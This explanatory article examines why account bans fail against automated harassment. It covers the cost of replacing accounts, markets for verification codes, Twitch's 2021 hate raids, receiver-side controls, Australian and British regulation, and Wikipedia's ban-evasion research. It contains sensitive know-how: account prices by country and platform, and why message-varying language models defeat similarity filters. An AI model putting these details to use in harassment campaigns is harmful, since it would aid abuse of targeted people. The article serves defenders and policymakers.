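# Automated harassment at scale and the limits of banning accounts

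## What an account ban does, and what it costs to start again

Online harassment is abuse aimed at a particular person, such as threats, insults, sexual comments, false accusations, or contact that continues after the person has asked for it to stop. It becomes automated when software does part of the work, such as opening accounts, choosing targets, or writing and posting the messages. Older software could only repeat the same message, which made it fairly easy to filter. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a different message each time. Where a model's safeguards fail or are missing, it can write abuse tailored to a named person, continue the exchange when that person replies, and keep up an invented character for weeks, for a fraction of a cent a message.

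Social media platforms respond to harassment mainly by penalising the account that sent it. These penalties, called account-level enforcement, range from restrictions (for example, the account can read but not post) to temporary suspensions and permanent bans. The harm comes from the account's operator, the person or organisation that runs it, and an operator who loses one account can usually open another. Doing this after a ban is called ban evasion. How much a ban achieves depends mostly on the replacement cost, which is the money, time and effort needed to get a working account again.

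Banning accounts is the usual remedy for automated harassment, but platforms aren't the only ones who can act. A company that runs a language model can try to stop it from writing the abuse, and organizations that verify people's identities, such as phone companies, banks and governments, can make new accounts harder to get. The case for these other measures depends largely on where bans fall short.

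### From report to return

In an invented but ordinary case, a local councillor wakes to eleven messages from a stranger's account, some of them obscene and one naming her street. She picks a category from the platform's reporting menu and submits a report. Software sorts the report by urgency and may resolve it automatically. Otherwise, a reviewer compares the messages with the platform's rules, often without knowing of any history between the two people. If the reviewer finds a breach, the platform can delete the messages or restrict, suspend or ban the account. The platform notifies the sender, who can often appeal.

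That evening the sender opens a new account and the messages start again. The new account has no record of penalties, and the councillor's block applied only to the old one. Unless the platform recognises the returning user, which is hard to do, she has to read at least a few of the messages to know what they are, and start reporting from the beginning. The ban still gave her a day's respite, and a less determined sender might have given up.

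All this assumes that the report led to a ban. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought fake likes, comments and followers on seven platforms in late 2025 and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later the platforms had removed 50.4% of these accounts on average, up from 13% the year before, though the rate ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on the Russian network VKontakte. The researchers then reported a sample of the remaining accounts and waited five days. No platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5%. The sample was presumably a hard one, since the platforms' own detection had already failed to remove these accounts for five weeks. The accounts also sold engagement, and a report of a violent threat may well get quicker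 attention.

### Four kinds of harassment

One person sends the councillor abusive messages directly and will not stop. Bans are best suited to persistent abuse by a single person, because penalising the account penalises the abuser for as long as the account lasts.

A pile-on is abuse of one person by many accounts at once. Each message may look minor alone, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time finds little to punish, even when the target has received four hundred in a morning. The accounts may belong to four hundred angry people, or they may be sockpuppets, which are accounts run by one person who hides the connection between them. Similar writing used to expose sockpuppets, but a language model can write in a different style for each account.

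In a reputational attack, the operator publishes false or degrading claims about the target where employers, voters or neighbours will find them, and may never message her. Banning the account a week later may take the post down, but it does not undo what people have read or delete the copies they have made, so removing the post quickly matters far more than making the ban permanent.

In mass reporting, attackers file many false complaints about the councillor so that the platform suspends her. This attack is easier when a platform penalises accounts faster and with less human review, which is a problem for anyone who proposes quicker bans as the answer to other kinds of harassment. She also has more to lose than the attackers, because she has spent years building up her account and its followers, while the accounts that complain about her may have cost a few cents each.

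### The cost of a delivered message

An operator who expects to lose accounts will treat them as a running expense. Let *w* be the cost of writing one message, *c* the replacement cost of an account, and *n* the number of messages an account delivers before the platform removes it. Each delivered message then costs

*w* + *c*/*n*

because the price of the account spreads over everything it managed to send. (In mass reporting, a false complaint counts as a message.)

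The figures here are illustrative. Replacing an account costs $0.30. A person paid $12 an hour to write abuse might spend a minute on each message, so *w*, the cost of writing one message, is $0.20. For a language model, *w* might be $0.001.

| Cost per delivered message | *n* = 20 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | $0.215 | $0.230 | $0.500 |
| Language model | $0.016 | $0.031 | $0.301 |

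If the platform removes accounts after ten messages instead of twenty, the human's cost rises by about 7% and the model's by about 94%. Those percentages are the account's share of the total cost in each case. Account bans therefore affect almost all of the model's cost but little of the human's, which is mostly labour that the platform doesn't control.

This is good news for platforms in relative terms, but in absolute terms both costs rose by the same 1.5 cents per message. A thousand machine-written messages cost $16 before the improvement and $31 after it. To raise the model's cost per message to the $0.215 that the human was paying, the platform would have to remove accounts after one or two messages, or raise the cost of replacing an account from $0.30 to $4.28.

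Faster removal also has a limit. An account that delivers even one message has served its purpose, so removal after delivery can never raise the cost per message above *w* + *c*. Sending fifty messages from fifty accounts, each banned after its first message, would cost $15.05, and the target would still receive all fifty. Only a measure that stops messages before they arrive can raise the cost further.

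The formula leaves out the operator's time and the risk of being identified, which are the real deterrents for many people. Automation reduces the time needed. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues fully automated registration on four of the seven platforms, though Facebook and Bluesky suspended their accounts immediately.

### What an account costs

Most platforms try to tie each new account to a real phone by texting a code to the user's number, but vendors sell these codes. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge track the prices in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in December 2025, describes the index, which according to the abstract gives a daily price for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The team found seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic, and now draws prices and stock levels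 from four of the largest. COTSI's *Methodology* explains that each average price gives more weight to offers with more verifications in stock.

Verification prices vary widely between countries. Over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Prices also vary by platform. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Roozenbeek told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

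Japan's price of $4.93 would more than meet the $4.28 in the example above. But it protects people in Japan less than it seems to, because an operator on Facebook or Instagram can register an account in a country where accounts are cheap and use it in one where they are expensive. WhatsApp and Telegram show an account's phone number, and therefore its country, so operators there have to buy locally. The Cambridge team's price data support this explanation. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the team found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram.

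Buying a verification does not guarantee a working account. When the University of Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the average American price of $0.26 comes to about $0.29 per success with the better vendor and $1.24 with the worse. Platforms can therefore make banned accounts more expensive to replace by getting better at refusing suspect numbers, even if the market price stays the same.

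Finished accounts can sell for less than the verification they need. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found ready-made accounts for roughly 1 to 12 euro cents on six platforms and about 70 cents on VKontakte. The prices are this low partly because one SIM card can serve several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, modelled the saving with prices from 2013 and 2014, the last full matching set anyone published. A single-use code cost $0.14. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42 and could carry at least five accounts, so a defender who priced every account at one code overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Replacing the old code price with Cambridge's recent American and British ones gave a factor of 1.2 to 4.3.

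Maleki and colleagues' comparison of remedies is more useful to a platform than the factor itself. At the higher SIM price, raising the price of codes increased costs only for honest users, because the attacker was buying SIM cards instead. A limit of three accounts per number eliminated the attacker's saving without changing the price of a first account. The researchers did not model the burden this limit would place on people who have good reason to keep several accounts on one number.

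### Cheap names and the distrust of newcomers

Platforms could make new accounts expensive. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how free new identities affect a community and the drawbacks of doing without them.

In one model, members of a community play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, meeting in random pairs each round. Two who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get nothing. A member who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. Everyone can see the past conduct attached to each name, and in every round a share α of the members leaves and is replaced by newcomers. If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone cooperating: members defect against anyone who broke the rule in the last round. If members can change names freely, the rule fails, because a member can cheat, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer.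 The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but then one malicious member or one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone.

One convention does survive, which Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Established members sometimes refuse to cooperate with newcomers, and newcomers put up with it. This puts anyone with a new name at a disadvantage, even though the name itself is free. It also reduces cooperation overall: if α is the share of members replaced each round, the average payoff drops from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or by about 5% when a tenth are replaced. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better. Suspicion of newcomers is therefore built into any place where names are free, and it falls on people who have done nothing wrong. The paper describes an online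 group of some 400 parents of premature babies, in which a girl had posed as a parent for months. Afterwards the members agreed to let a coordinator check that they really were parents, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off.

A platform that stops new accounts from messaging strangers is imposing dues of this kind. Dues keep ordinary members honest because those members want the standing that comes later. They are weaker against harassment, for a reason already present in the model. It assumes that a small fraction of players are malicious and enjoy seeing others suffer, and nothing in the convention reforms them. Software can also wait out the restriction more easily than people can, and an operator can keep older accounts in reserve.

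Friedman and Resnick also see a problem with entry fees, because a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat shuts out poor members who would have behaved. The $4.28 in the earlier example is trivial to a salaried person with a grudge but a real obstacle to a schoolchild or a user in a poor country. They preferred a third option, in which a trusted intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym per community and uses encryption so that even the intermediary cannot tell who holds which pseudonym. A banned person could then not rejoin that community under a new pseudonym, and nobody would have to reveal their identity to the community.

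A year later, John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, argued in *The Sybil Attack* that a community could not, in practice, manage without the intermediary. A Sybil attack means gaining influence over a system by controlling many identities that appear independent, and a pile-on by sockpuppets is one. Douceur was writing about networks of computers that share work with no one in charge, but the reasoning is general. Two strangers can prove that they are two only by doing something that one could not do alone, so every test of distinctness is a test of resources. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. Unless everyone takes the test at the same time, the attacker can also reuse the same resources to pass it any number of times. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not help, because if *q* vouchers are enough, an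 attacker who already holds *q* identities can admit as many more as it likes.

Testing whether identities belong to different participants would work only if all participants had nearly equal resources, if the system tested them all at once, and if it required more identities to vouch for a newcomer than there were faulty participants. Douceur thought none of these conditions realistic on a large scale. His alternative was a central authority that vouches for one identity per participant.

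Douceur's argument still applies to a social media platform, even though it has someone in charge, because the platform only certifies accounts. To link an account to a person, it relies on phone companies, which never undertook to give each person only one number. Douceur had warned about systems that unknowingly rely on such an authority. A phone number that can verify one account today and another tomorrow is an example of the reusable resource he described, and the operator of a SIM farm corresponds to his attacker with more resources than everyone else.

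### What a ban takes from an influencer

To some people, an account is worth far more than the cents it costs to replace, because it has followers. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) covers 38,000 accounts listed for sale, with a median asking price of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok, thousands of times the price of a verification. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) records 4,641 YouTube listings on Fameswap, a marketplace for accounts, with a combined 823 million subscribers and a total asking price of $160.4 million, or about $195 per thousand subscribers. Asking prices may differ from what buyers pay. The 1,590 Fameswap transactions with a disclosed price, across all platforms, averaged about $730.

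An influencer who loses an account starts the new one with no followers, and the old followers have to find it. A harasser who only wants to reach the councillor loses a blank account, and can find her again from a new one by typing her name.

The best-known evidence that bans work concerns people of the first sort. On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter (now X) suspended President Donald Trump and began removing about 70,000 associated accounts. A 2024 study in *Nature* by McCabe and colleagues found that the removals measurably reduced the overall circulation of misinformation on the platform, according to Tech Policy Press. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) cites the same study for the finding that people who had followed the banned accounts tended to share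 less misinformation afterwards.

Later research on account bans has found mixed effects. In *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets about COVID vaccines from 2020 to 2022. The odds that a tweet came from a member of the community around Trump's account fell to about a seventh of what earlier trends predicted, and stayed low. Among nearby right-wing influencers and commentators, the odds roughly tripled over the following two years, and their tweets spread further per follower. The data cover one subject and the researchers claim only an association, but part of the audience seems to have found other people to listen to. Buntain and Snegovaya, who followed a survey sample of Twitter users, found that the news these users shared became more extreme just after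 the removals, then drifted back towards the centre.

All of these studies measure what happens to an audience, and none measures whether a particular person kept receiving abuse. Their findings most plausibly apply to harassment when a prominent account starts a pile-on by directing its followers at a target. Banning that account removes its operator's means of reaching those followers, and a new account with no followers cannot direct them at the target again. The findings are less likely to apply to an operator with a few hundred sockpuppets, who doesn't need followers to harass someone.

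## Hate raids on Twitch: limiting who can reach a target

Twitch is a live video platform where viewers chat while a streamer broadcasts. From July to October 2021, attackers used scripted accounts to flood these chats with slurs and threats. Streamers called the attacks hate raids, after raids, a friendly Twitch custom in which a streamer sends their audience to another channel. Language models were not yet in wide use, and most of the accounts pasted the same text. Twitch banned the accounts quickly, but they had no followers to lose, and most had already sent their only message.

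### Sixty raids in two weeks

For *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), Han, Seering and colleagues recorded the public chat of 9,664 channels from 2 to 16 September 2021, about 245 million messages. They also interviewed seven streamers who were Black, LGBTQ+ or both, and two developers of moderation software.

To find the raids, the researchers began with a list of 1.3 million suspected bot accounts that Twitch users had compiled. Only 516 of these had written anything in the recorded chats. The researchers then searched for messages at least 95% similar to theirs, which also caught copies with a few random characters added, and repeated the search until it found nothing new. This added 1,067 accounts, for a total of 1,583. The search therefore found two thirds of the known attackers only because they had posted almost the same words as accounts already under suspicion. If a language model had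 written each message afresh, the search would have missed most of the attackers.

The accounts sent 2,947 messages in 60 raids on 57 channels. The median raid involved 32 accounts and the largest 222, and most raids lasted less than 16 seconds. About four in five accounts sent a single message per raid. In the earlier formula, *n* was about 1.9 messages per account, and faster bans could hardly have lowered it. Even at the earlier $0.30 per account, the 36 messages of a median raid would have cost about $6. At the time, an operator could open a Twitch account with only an email address.

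Han and colleagues recorded only channels that averaged at least 100 viewers, to respect the privacy of small communities, but nearly 99% of Twitch streams had fewer than 50. The streamers they interviewed described much longer attacks. One was raided for three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour stream, and raids continued for two weeks. The recorded chats contain nothing like this, so the 16-second burst may be typical only of large channels.

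### How the attackers chose channels

News reports described the raids as attacks on Black and LGBTQ+ streamers, and the data partly support this. In May 2021 Twitch had introduced more than 350 tags, many of them identity labels, to help viewers find streamers they might like, but software can search the tags too. Of the raided channels, 13.5% carried an LGBTQIA+ tag, compared with 2.4% of the others, and 9.6% carried a Black or African American tag, compared with 0.2%. Both differences are statistically significant, but they are based on few cases because the data include only 57 raided channels.

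Most of the raided streamers, however, were white. The researchers judged from the video that people of colour made up 35% of raided streamers, compared with 41% of a random sample of channels. Anti-Black racism appeared in 59 of the 60 raids, whoever was streaming. Han and colleagues call this "canned hate", general abuse that attackers reused from channel to channel.

The interviews describe more personal attacks. Attackers found one streamer's address and spread it so widely that more than 70 people sent the streamer screenshots of it. They also threatened the streamer's children, and the streamer went to the police and hired a lawyer. The interviews and the channel recordings can both be accurate. The recordings exclude nearly all small channels, and researching a person and writing abuse to fit them took so much effort that attackers could do it to only a few people. A language model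 removes much of that effort, so canned hate is probably the part of the 2021 raids least likely to recur in the same form.

### What streamers did for themselves

Streamers and volunteer developers built the first defences within days of the raids gaining public attention. Many streamers set up a panic button, a single key that let only followers or paying subscribers post in the chat, or limited messages to Twitch's small pictures, called emotes. Some versions also cleared the screen and turned off alerts. A streamer called nutty published one that also changed the studio lights and posted sarcastic replies.

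On 14 August 2021, a developer known as Sery asked Twitch users for examples of raid messages. A couple of weeks later, Sery had a working moderation bot, Sery_Bot, which checked accounts in the chat against shared blocklists. Sery later added checks on account age and a scan of profile pictures for repeated images such as swastikas. Within two months, the bot was running on more than 55,000 channels. Twitch released Shield Mode, its official equivalent of the panic button, in late November 2022.

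Streamers told Han and colleagues that these tools helped a great deal but did not end the raids. The researchers did not compare channels with and without the tools, and they counted only messages that reached the chat, so the study cannot show how many messages the tools stopped. The panic button also silences the regular audience along with the attackers. One developer traced the early raids to a few people who had shouted racist abuse at a streamer during a game. The streamer ended the broadcast at once, and the attackers, pleased with the reaction, came back.

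Some streamers also stopped using identity tags, or advised others to stop. This made them harder to find, both for attackers and for the viewers the tags were meant to attract.

### What Twitch did

Twitch first responded by banning the accounts, and by the usual standards of enforcement it did this well. When Han and colleagues later looked up the accounts, they could retrieve details for only 33 because Twitch had disabled the others. But a ban that follows a report and a review comes too late to stop an attack that lasts 16 seconds.

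On 9 September 2021 Twitch sued two users known to it only as CruzzControl and CreatineOverdose. The law firm WSGR describes the suit as an attempt to deal with people who keep returning after a ban. Screenshot Media's *Twitch sues users over ‘hate raids’ targeted at black and LGBTQ streamers* reports that Twitch linked about 3,000 bot accounts to CruzzControl alone. That is nearly twice as many as Han and colleagues identified in their whole sample. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Twitch sues users over hate raids*, Twitch alleged in its complaint that the two had got round earlier bans by opening new accounts and regularly changing their code.

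A lawsuit penalises the operator rather than an account that can be replaced for thirty cents, but the company must first identify the operator. Twitch did not have the defendants' legal names. It believed that one lived in the Netherlands and the other in Austria, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Twitch are suing two users for leading "hate raids"*. The suit did not immediately stop the raids. Han and colleagues refer to a major spike in late September.

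Towards the end of the wave, Twitch let streamers require a verified phone number from anyone who wanted to chat. One streamer welcomed this and wondered why it had taken so long. The researchers had stopped recording chats by 16 September and do not compare raids before and after the change. The requirement must have raised the cost of replacing a banned account, though in many countries by only a few cents.

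At the end of November 2021, Twitch introduced a tool that flags accounts likely to belong to someone the channel has already banned, and in 2022 it let channels share their bans with one another. Han and colleagues finished their interviews before either appeared, but their data give some idea of what shared bans could have done. Just over 20% of the accounts sent hate messages in two or more of the recorded channels. A shared ban could at best have stopped those accounts at their second channel, and could not have stopped accounts that attacked once and never returned.

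In March 2022, streamers on Cozy.tv, a site founded by the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, organised another wave of raids against women and LGBTQ+ streamers on Twitch. These attackers typed their messages themselves, so Han and colleagues think that security measures against bots would probably not have deterred them.

### Controls at the receiving end

A receiver-side control limits who can reach a person or channel, whichever account is sending. When a message arrives, the platform checks it against a condition the recipient has chosen, then delivers, holds or refuses it. Most of these conditions concern the account or its history with the recipient, not the wording of the message, so an attacker can't get past them by using a language model to vary the text or keep it polite. It matters much more whether the attacker can easily meet the condition with many accounts.

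A platform can set a **minimum account age**, refusing messages from accounts younger than, say, a week. Han and colleagues report that a quarter of the raiding accounts were created within about two days of their first appearance and 3% several weeks ahead, but details were available for so few accounts that it is unclear how many these shares describe. They suggest that a delay between opening an account and taking part might have prevented many of the raids. The rule delays an operator who plans ahead only once. Someone who loses 100 accounts a day needs to keep 700 ageing to meet a seven-day rule, and after the first week can attack as often as before. The more lasting benefit is that the platform has a week to notice these idle accounts before they can send a message.

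**Verified chat** requires an account to have a confirmed phone number, or sometimes an email address, before it can write. It applies whatever the messages say, and its protection is roughly proportional to what attackers must spend to verify an account. Some streamers confused it with two-factor authentication, which protects a streamer's own account from takeover but doesn't limit who can write in the chat.

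**Follower-only chat** lets only accounts that follow the channel write, and the streamer can require that they have followed it for some time. Following is free, so this is mainly another waiting period. It also doesn't prevent abuse through follow alerts. In 2021, attackers put a streamer's home address in an account's name and followed the channel repeatedly, which could show the address to the audience through these alerts. A follower-only rule needs to cover alerts and usernames as well as messages. Limiting chat to subscribers is much stricter, because subscribing usually costs money.

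**Slow mode** makes each account wait a set time between messages. It helps against one person who posts repeatedly, but it would have made little difference to the raids, because four in five accounts wrote only once and the rest sent a median of two messages.

**Review of first messages.** A moderator reads an account's first message before anyone else can see it. This suits the raids of 2021 very well, since most accounts sent one message and repeated slurs are easy to recognise. But a moderator, often a volunteer, still has to read the abuse, and at five seconds a message the largest raid would have taken more than 18 minutes to clear. Unlike the other controls, this one depends on what the message says. A moderator has no reason to reject a friendly greeting, and an approved account can then write anything. Reviewing later messages as well would help, but it would require considerable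 labour.

**A cap on messages from strangers.** A cap can apply to each sender, in which case it has the same weakness as slow mode, or to everything the target receives from people she does not know. In the second case, suppose that the platform delivers *m* messages from strangers an hour, chosen at random, while attackers send *a* and genuine strangers send *g*. If the total exceeds the cap, the average number of abusive messages she receives is

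*m* × *a*/(*a* + *g*)

which can never be more than *m*. With a cap of 10, 495 abusive messages and 5 genuine ones, she gets 10 messages instead of 500. Doubling the number of attacking accounts changes almost nothing, however little they cost and however well they write, which is true of no other control here. But 9.9 of the 10 messages are abusive on average, and each genuine stranger has a 2% chance of getting through. The attackers can no longer flood her, but they can cut her off from everyone she doesn't already know. Favouring senders with some history on the platform would improve the odds for established users and worsen them for new ones.

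Another approach is to treat abuse like spam. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment* examines a proposal in which software detects likely abuse and moves it to a separate folder, which the target can read, ignore or hand to someone she trusts. Mistakes do less damage than they would if the software blocked messages outright, because the target can still find a misfiled message. The proposal also calls for flags on especially dangerous content. Without them, a target who never opens the folder could miss a credible threat.

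Abuse is harder to detect when it is worded politely. A message that wishes a councillor well and mentions her daughter's school would frighten her, but it contains no word that a filter would catch. Consumer Reports recommends combining several signals to detect coordinated harassment, which would at least reduce the reliance on wording.

### What the limits cost

These limits mostly burden strangers with good reasons to write. A new viewer who finds the chat closed to accounts under a week old may go elsewhere, and someone without their own phone number may never get in. These are the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, except that each channel imposes them instead of the community as a whole.

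Strict controls also burden the people they protect. One streamer told Han and colleagues that blocking people who wanted to watch would drive them to other channels, and a streamer trying to build an audience especially needs newcomers. The councillor likewise has to hear from constituents who are nearly all strangers to her, and many of a journalist's sources are strangers too. People in such jobs can tolerate strict controls for an evening but not for a year, which is an argument for settings that tighten during an attack and relax afterwards, as the panic buttons did.

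No Twitch setting can stop attackers from reaching a streamer on other platforms or by phone. Four of the seven streamers saw the raids as part of a larger campaign on several platforms. Attackers targeted streamers' servers on the group chat service Discord, posted videos containing one streamer's personal details, and flooded that streamer's phone with calls.

### Regulators and pile-ons

Australia has considered treating an attack across several platforms as a single event. The Australian Government's *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2025), by Delia Rickard, uses "volumetric attack" to mean a pile-on, including one generated by a small group or a single bot operator. Rickard found that the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, had to assess complaints one post at a time, and so might be unable to consider the full scope of an attack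 from many accounts. The government already expected platforms to work together to detect such attacks, but Rickard found no example of them doing so.

The review recommended that the law define volumetric attacks and let the regulator send notices to several platforms in response to a single complaint. The regulator could use these notices to demand information, specify remedies and require platforms to report back. The target would not have to report four hundred messages separately, and it would not matter how many of the accounts had since been replaced. But the notices would be of little help during a raid because they would come afterwards.

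The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026), published in April, only "noted" both recommendations, meaning the government wanted further analysis before taking a position. The government thought a lasting definition would be hard to write, and promised to consider pile-ons while developing a general duty of care for platforms.

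Parliament passed that duty on 25 November 2026, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. The September exposure draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), did not define a volumetric attack among its new terms for the duty of care. It did recognise that material and conduct can cause harm in combination, which could help with a pile-on of individually minor messages. But its clause on harassment covered only conduct "intended to cause serious harm", and many people who join a pile-on don't intend serious harm or don't know how many others have joined. Rickard had recommended dropping a similar test of intent from the existing complaints scheme for that reason.

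The new law also requires platforms to offer "user empowerment tools". Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) describes these as controls over algorithmic feeds, which differ from controls over who can contact a user. According to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), the Minister would direct which tools platforms had to provide under the draft, so the Minister might add limits on contact from strangers if the definition is wide enough.

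On 25 November 2025, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, announced guidance on the safety of women and girls. The guidance names pile-ons among the abuses platforms should address (Ofcom, *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms*), and its measures include rate limits to reduce the impact of coordinated harassment (CADE Project, *Ofcom issues final guidance to improve online safety for women and girls*). If these limit only how often each account can post, the Twitch raids suggest that they will do little against a large supply of accounts that each post once. Limiting what one person can receive would do more.

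The guidance is voluntary (SCL, *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online*, 2025). Ofcom plans to report in summer 2027 on companies' progress and, if that progress is inadequate, will consider recommending that the government strengthen the Online Safety Act, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online*.

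## Ban evasion on Wikipedia: recognising a returning user

A ban would hinder a harasser far more if it also applied to their next account, but the platform would have to recognise that the same person had opened it. Twitch's tool for flagging likely evaders is proprietary, but Wikipedia does much of the same work in public. Anyone can read the editing history of its pages, and volunteer moderators keep records of the accounts they have traced to one person.

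Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) used those records for the first data-driven study of ban evasion, *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*. It covers harassment along with vandalism and the other kinds of misconduct that get people banned from Wikipedia.

### Pairing banned accounts with their successors

By March 2021, Wikipedia's moderators had identified 19,395 groups of sockpuppets. The researchers merged groups that shared accounts, which left 18,707, each run by one person or organisation. Because sockpuppets can operate at the same time, the researchers paired a banned account only with the next account opened in its group after the ban, and only if no other ban in the group came between the two. This produced 32,661 pairs. They kept only the first pair from each group so that a few very persistent people would not dominate the results, which left 8,551 pairs.

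They then compared the banned accounts whose owners returned with banned accounts from about the same dates that had no known successor, to learn which banned users come back. They also compared each successor with harmless accounts opened within a day of it, to learn how it differs from an ordinary newcomer, and with malicious accounts opened within a week of it, to learn how to tell it from an unrelated troublemaker.

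### What gave returning users away

Banned users who later returned had misbehaved less blatantly on their first account. That account lasted a median of 18 days and made 15 edits before the ban, compared with 4 hours and 3 edits for banned users with no known successor. They also edited more pages, swore less and chose fewer offensive usernames. The researchers conclude that future evaders are more subdued than other offenders. The difference may also arise because moderators have more evidence for recognising the successor of an account with 15 edits than of one with 3.

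At the median, a returning user's new account appeared 4 days and 20 hours after the ban, made six edits and lasted three and a half days. Its choice of pages was the clearest link to the banned account. On a scale where 0 means no pages in common and 1 means identical lists, banned accounts averaged 0.12 when paired with the same user's new account and 0.0001 when paired with unrelated malicious accounts. Vocabulary differed less sharply, with an overlap of 0.118 for same-user pairs and 0.046 for unrelated pairs.

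In 31.8% of the pairs, the new account lasted longer than the one it replaced. These more successful evaders swore less than before and picked usernames less like their old ones, but they returned to the same pages more often than the evaders whom moderators caught sooner.

### How well software recognised them

The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on three kinds of feature. The edit-history features included the number of pages edited and, for pairs of accounts, the overlap between them. The language features covered vocabulary, meaning, sentiment and the use of words from psychological categories. The timing features were mostly dates, such as the weekday an account opened. The researchers left out usernames because users can easily change them.

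| Task | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a banned user will return | Banned accounts with no known successor | AUC 0.78 |
| Detect a successor after three edits | Harmless new accounts | AUC 0.85 |
| Detect a successor once someone has reported it | Unrelated malicious accounts | AUC 0.90 |
| Match a successor to the account it replaced | About 50 recently banned accounts | In the top five 99.2% of the time |

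AUC measures how well a model separates two groups. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.85 means the model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one 85% of the time. In the matching task, the right account usually came first. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on, was 0.97.

For predicting who would return, edit history alone scored 0.72, language alone 0.56 and timing alone 0.49.

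These results probably overstate how well the model would do on a live platform, because the sample contains only evaders who were caught. Wikipedia's moderators link accounts largely by their behaviour, so the pairs were bound to behave alike. Someone who came back with new interests and different behaviour would be missing from the pairs, and might even be in a comparison group as a harmless newcomer. To some extent, the scores measure how well software can reproduce the moderators' judgements. The sample also leaves out people who returned and behaved well, since every successor account in it was also banned.

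The matching task was also easier than a real search. The model received only accounts already known to be successors and chose among about 50 possible predecessors for each, while the researchers' list of banned Wikipedia accounts had more than 1.35 million entries.

### How Wikipedia investigates

An editor who suspects that two accounts belong to the same person opens a public case and links to the edits that look alike. A clerk or an administrator compares the accounts' behaviour and decides whether they are probably connected. Either can involve a checkuser, one of a small group of volunteers with access to confidential technical data. Under the rules on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, checkusers look at this data only if someone has presented clear behavioural evidence.

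According to Wikimedia's *CheckUser*, the data include the IP addresses an account has used, which identify its internet connections, and details of the browser and device. Wikipedia's guide to dealing with sockpuppets explains that a match shows only that two accounts used the same IP address and device, and that behaviour remains the most important evidence. Members of a household or students at a university may well share a connection. The data also go out of date, so in *How to file a good SPI* the Wikipedia editor Blablubbs advises anyone reporting the successor of a long-idle account to build a case that does not depend on the data.

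This work takes volunteers' time. On 11 December 2025 the list of cases had a backlog notice, and two cases filed in August were still open, although administrators had closed others within hours. The median successor account in Niverthi and colleagues' data had made its six edits within three and a half days. If those edits had been messages to the councillor, she would often have read them all before anyone looked at the case.

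The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has tried to shorten the search for returning users. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* describes a feature that flags suspicious accounts to checkusers without waiting for an editor to report them. On its research page about sockpuppet detection, Wikimedia says its models should support human decisions, not replace them. Niverthi and colleagues likewise warn moderators against penalising anyone on suspicion alone.

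### Temporary accounts

Until November 2025, anyone who edited the English Wikipedia without logging in left their IP address on the page's public history. This exposed them to strangers but also helped amateur investigators. Stanford's 2021 guide *How to Investigate Wikipedia* lists these addresses among the public information that makes Wikipedia unusually easy to investigate.

Logged-out editors now get a temporary account with a name such as "~2025-01234-78". Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025) report in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* that more than a thousand other wikis had already made the change. Administrators and some other approved editors can still see logged-out editors' IP addresses, as Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2025), explained in October. One reason for the change, according to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page, is to protect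 editors from political persecution.

An ordinary editor who suspects that a banned user has come back without logging in can therefore no longer check whether the IP address is familiar. The editor has to argue from behaviour or ask someone with access, who may not be able to share the answer. According to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*, a policy change in December 2025 explicitly allowed approved editors to use automatically revealed addresses in investigations, but prohibited them from linking a temporary account to its address in the public reason for a block.

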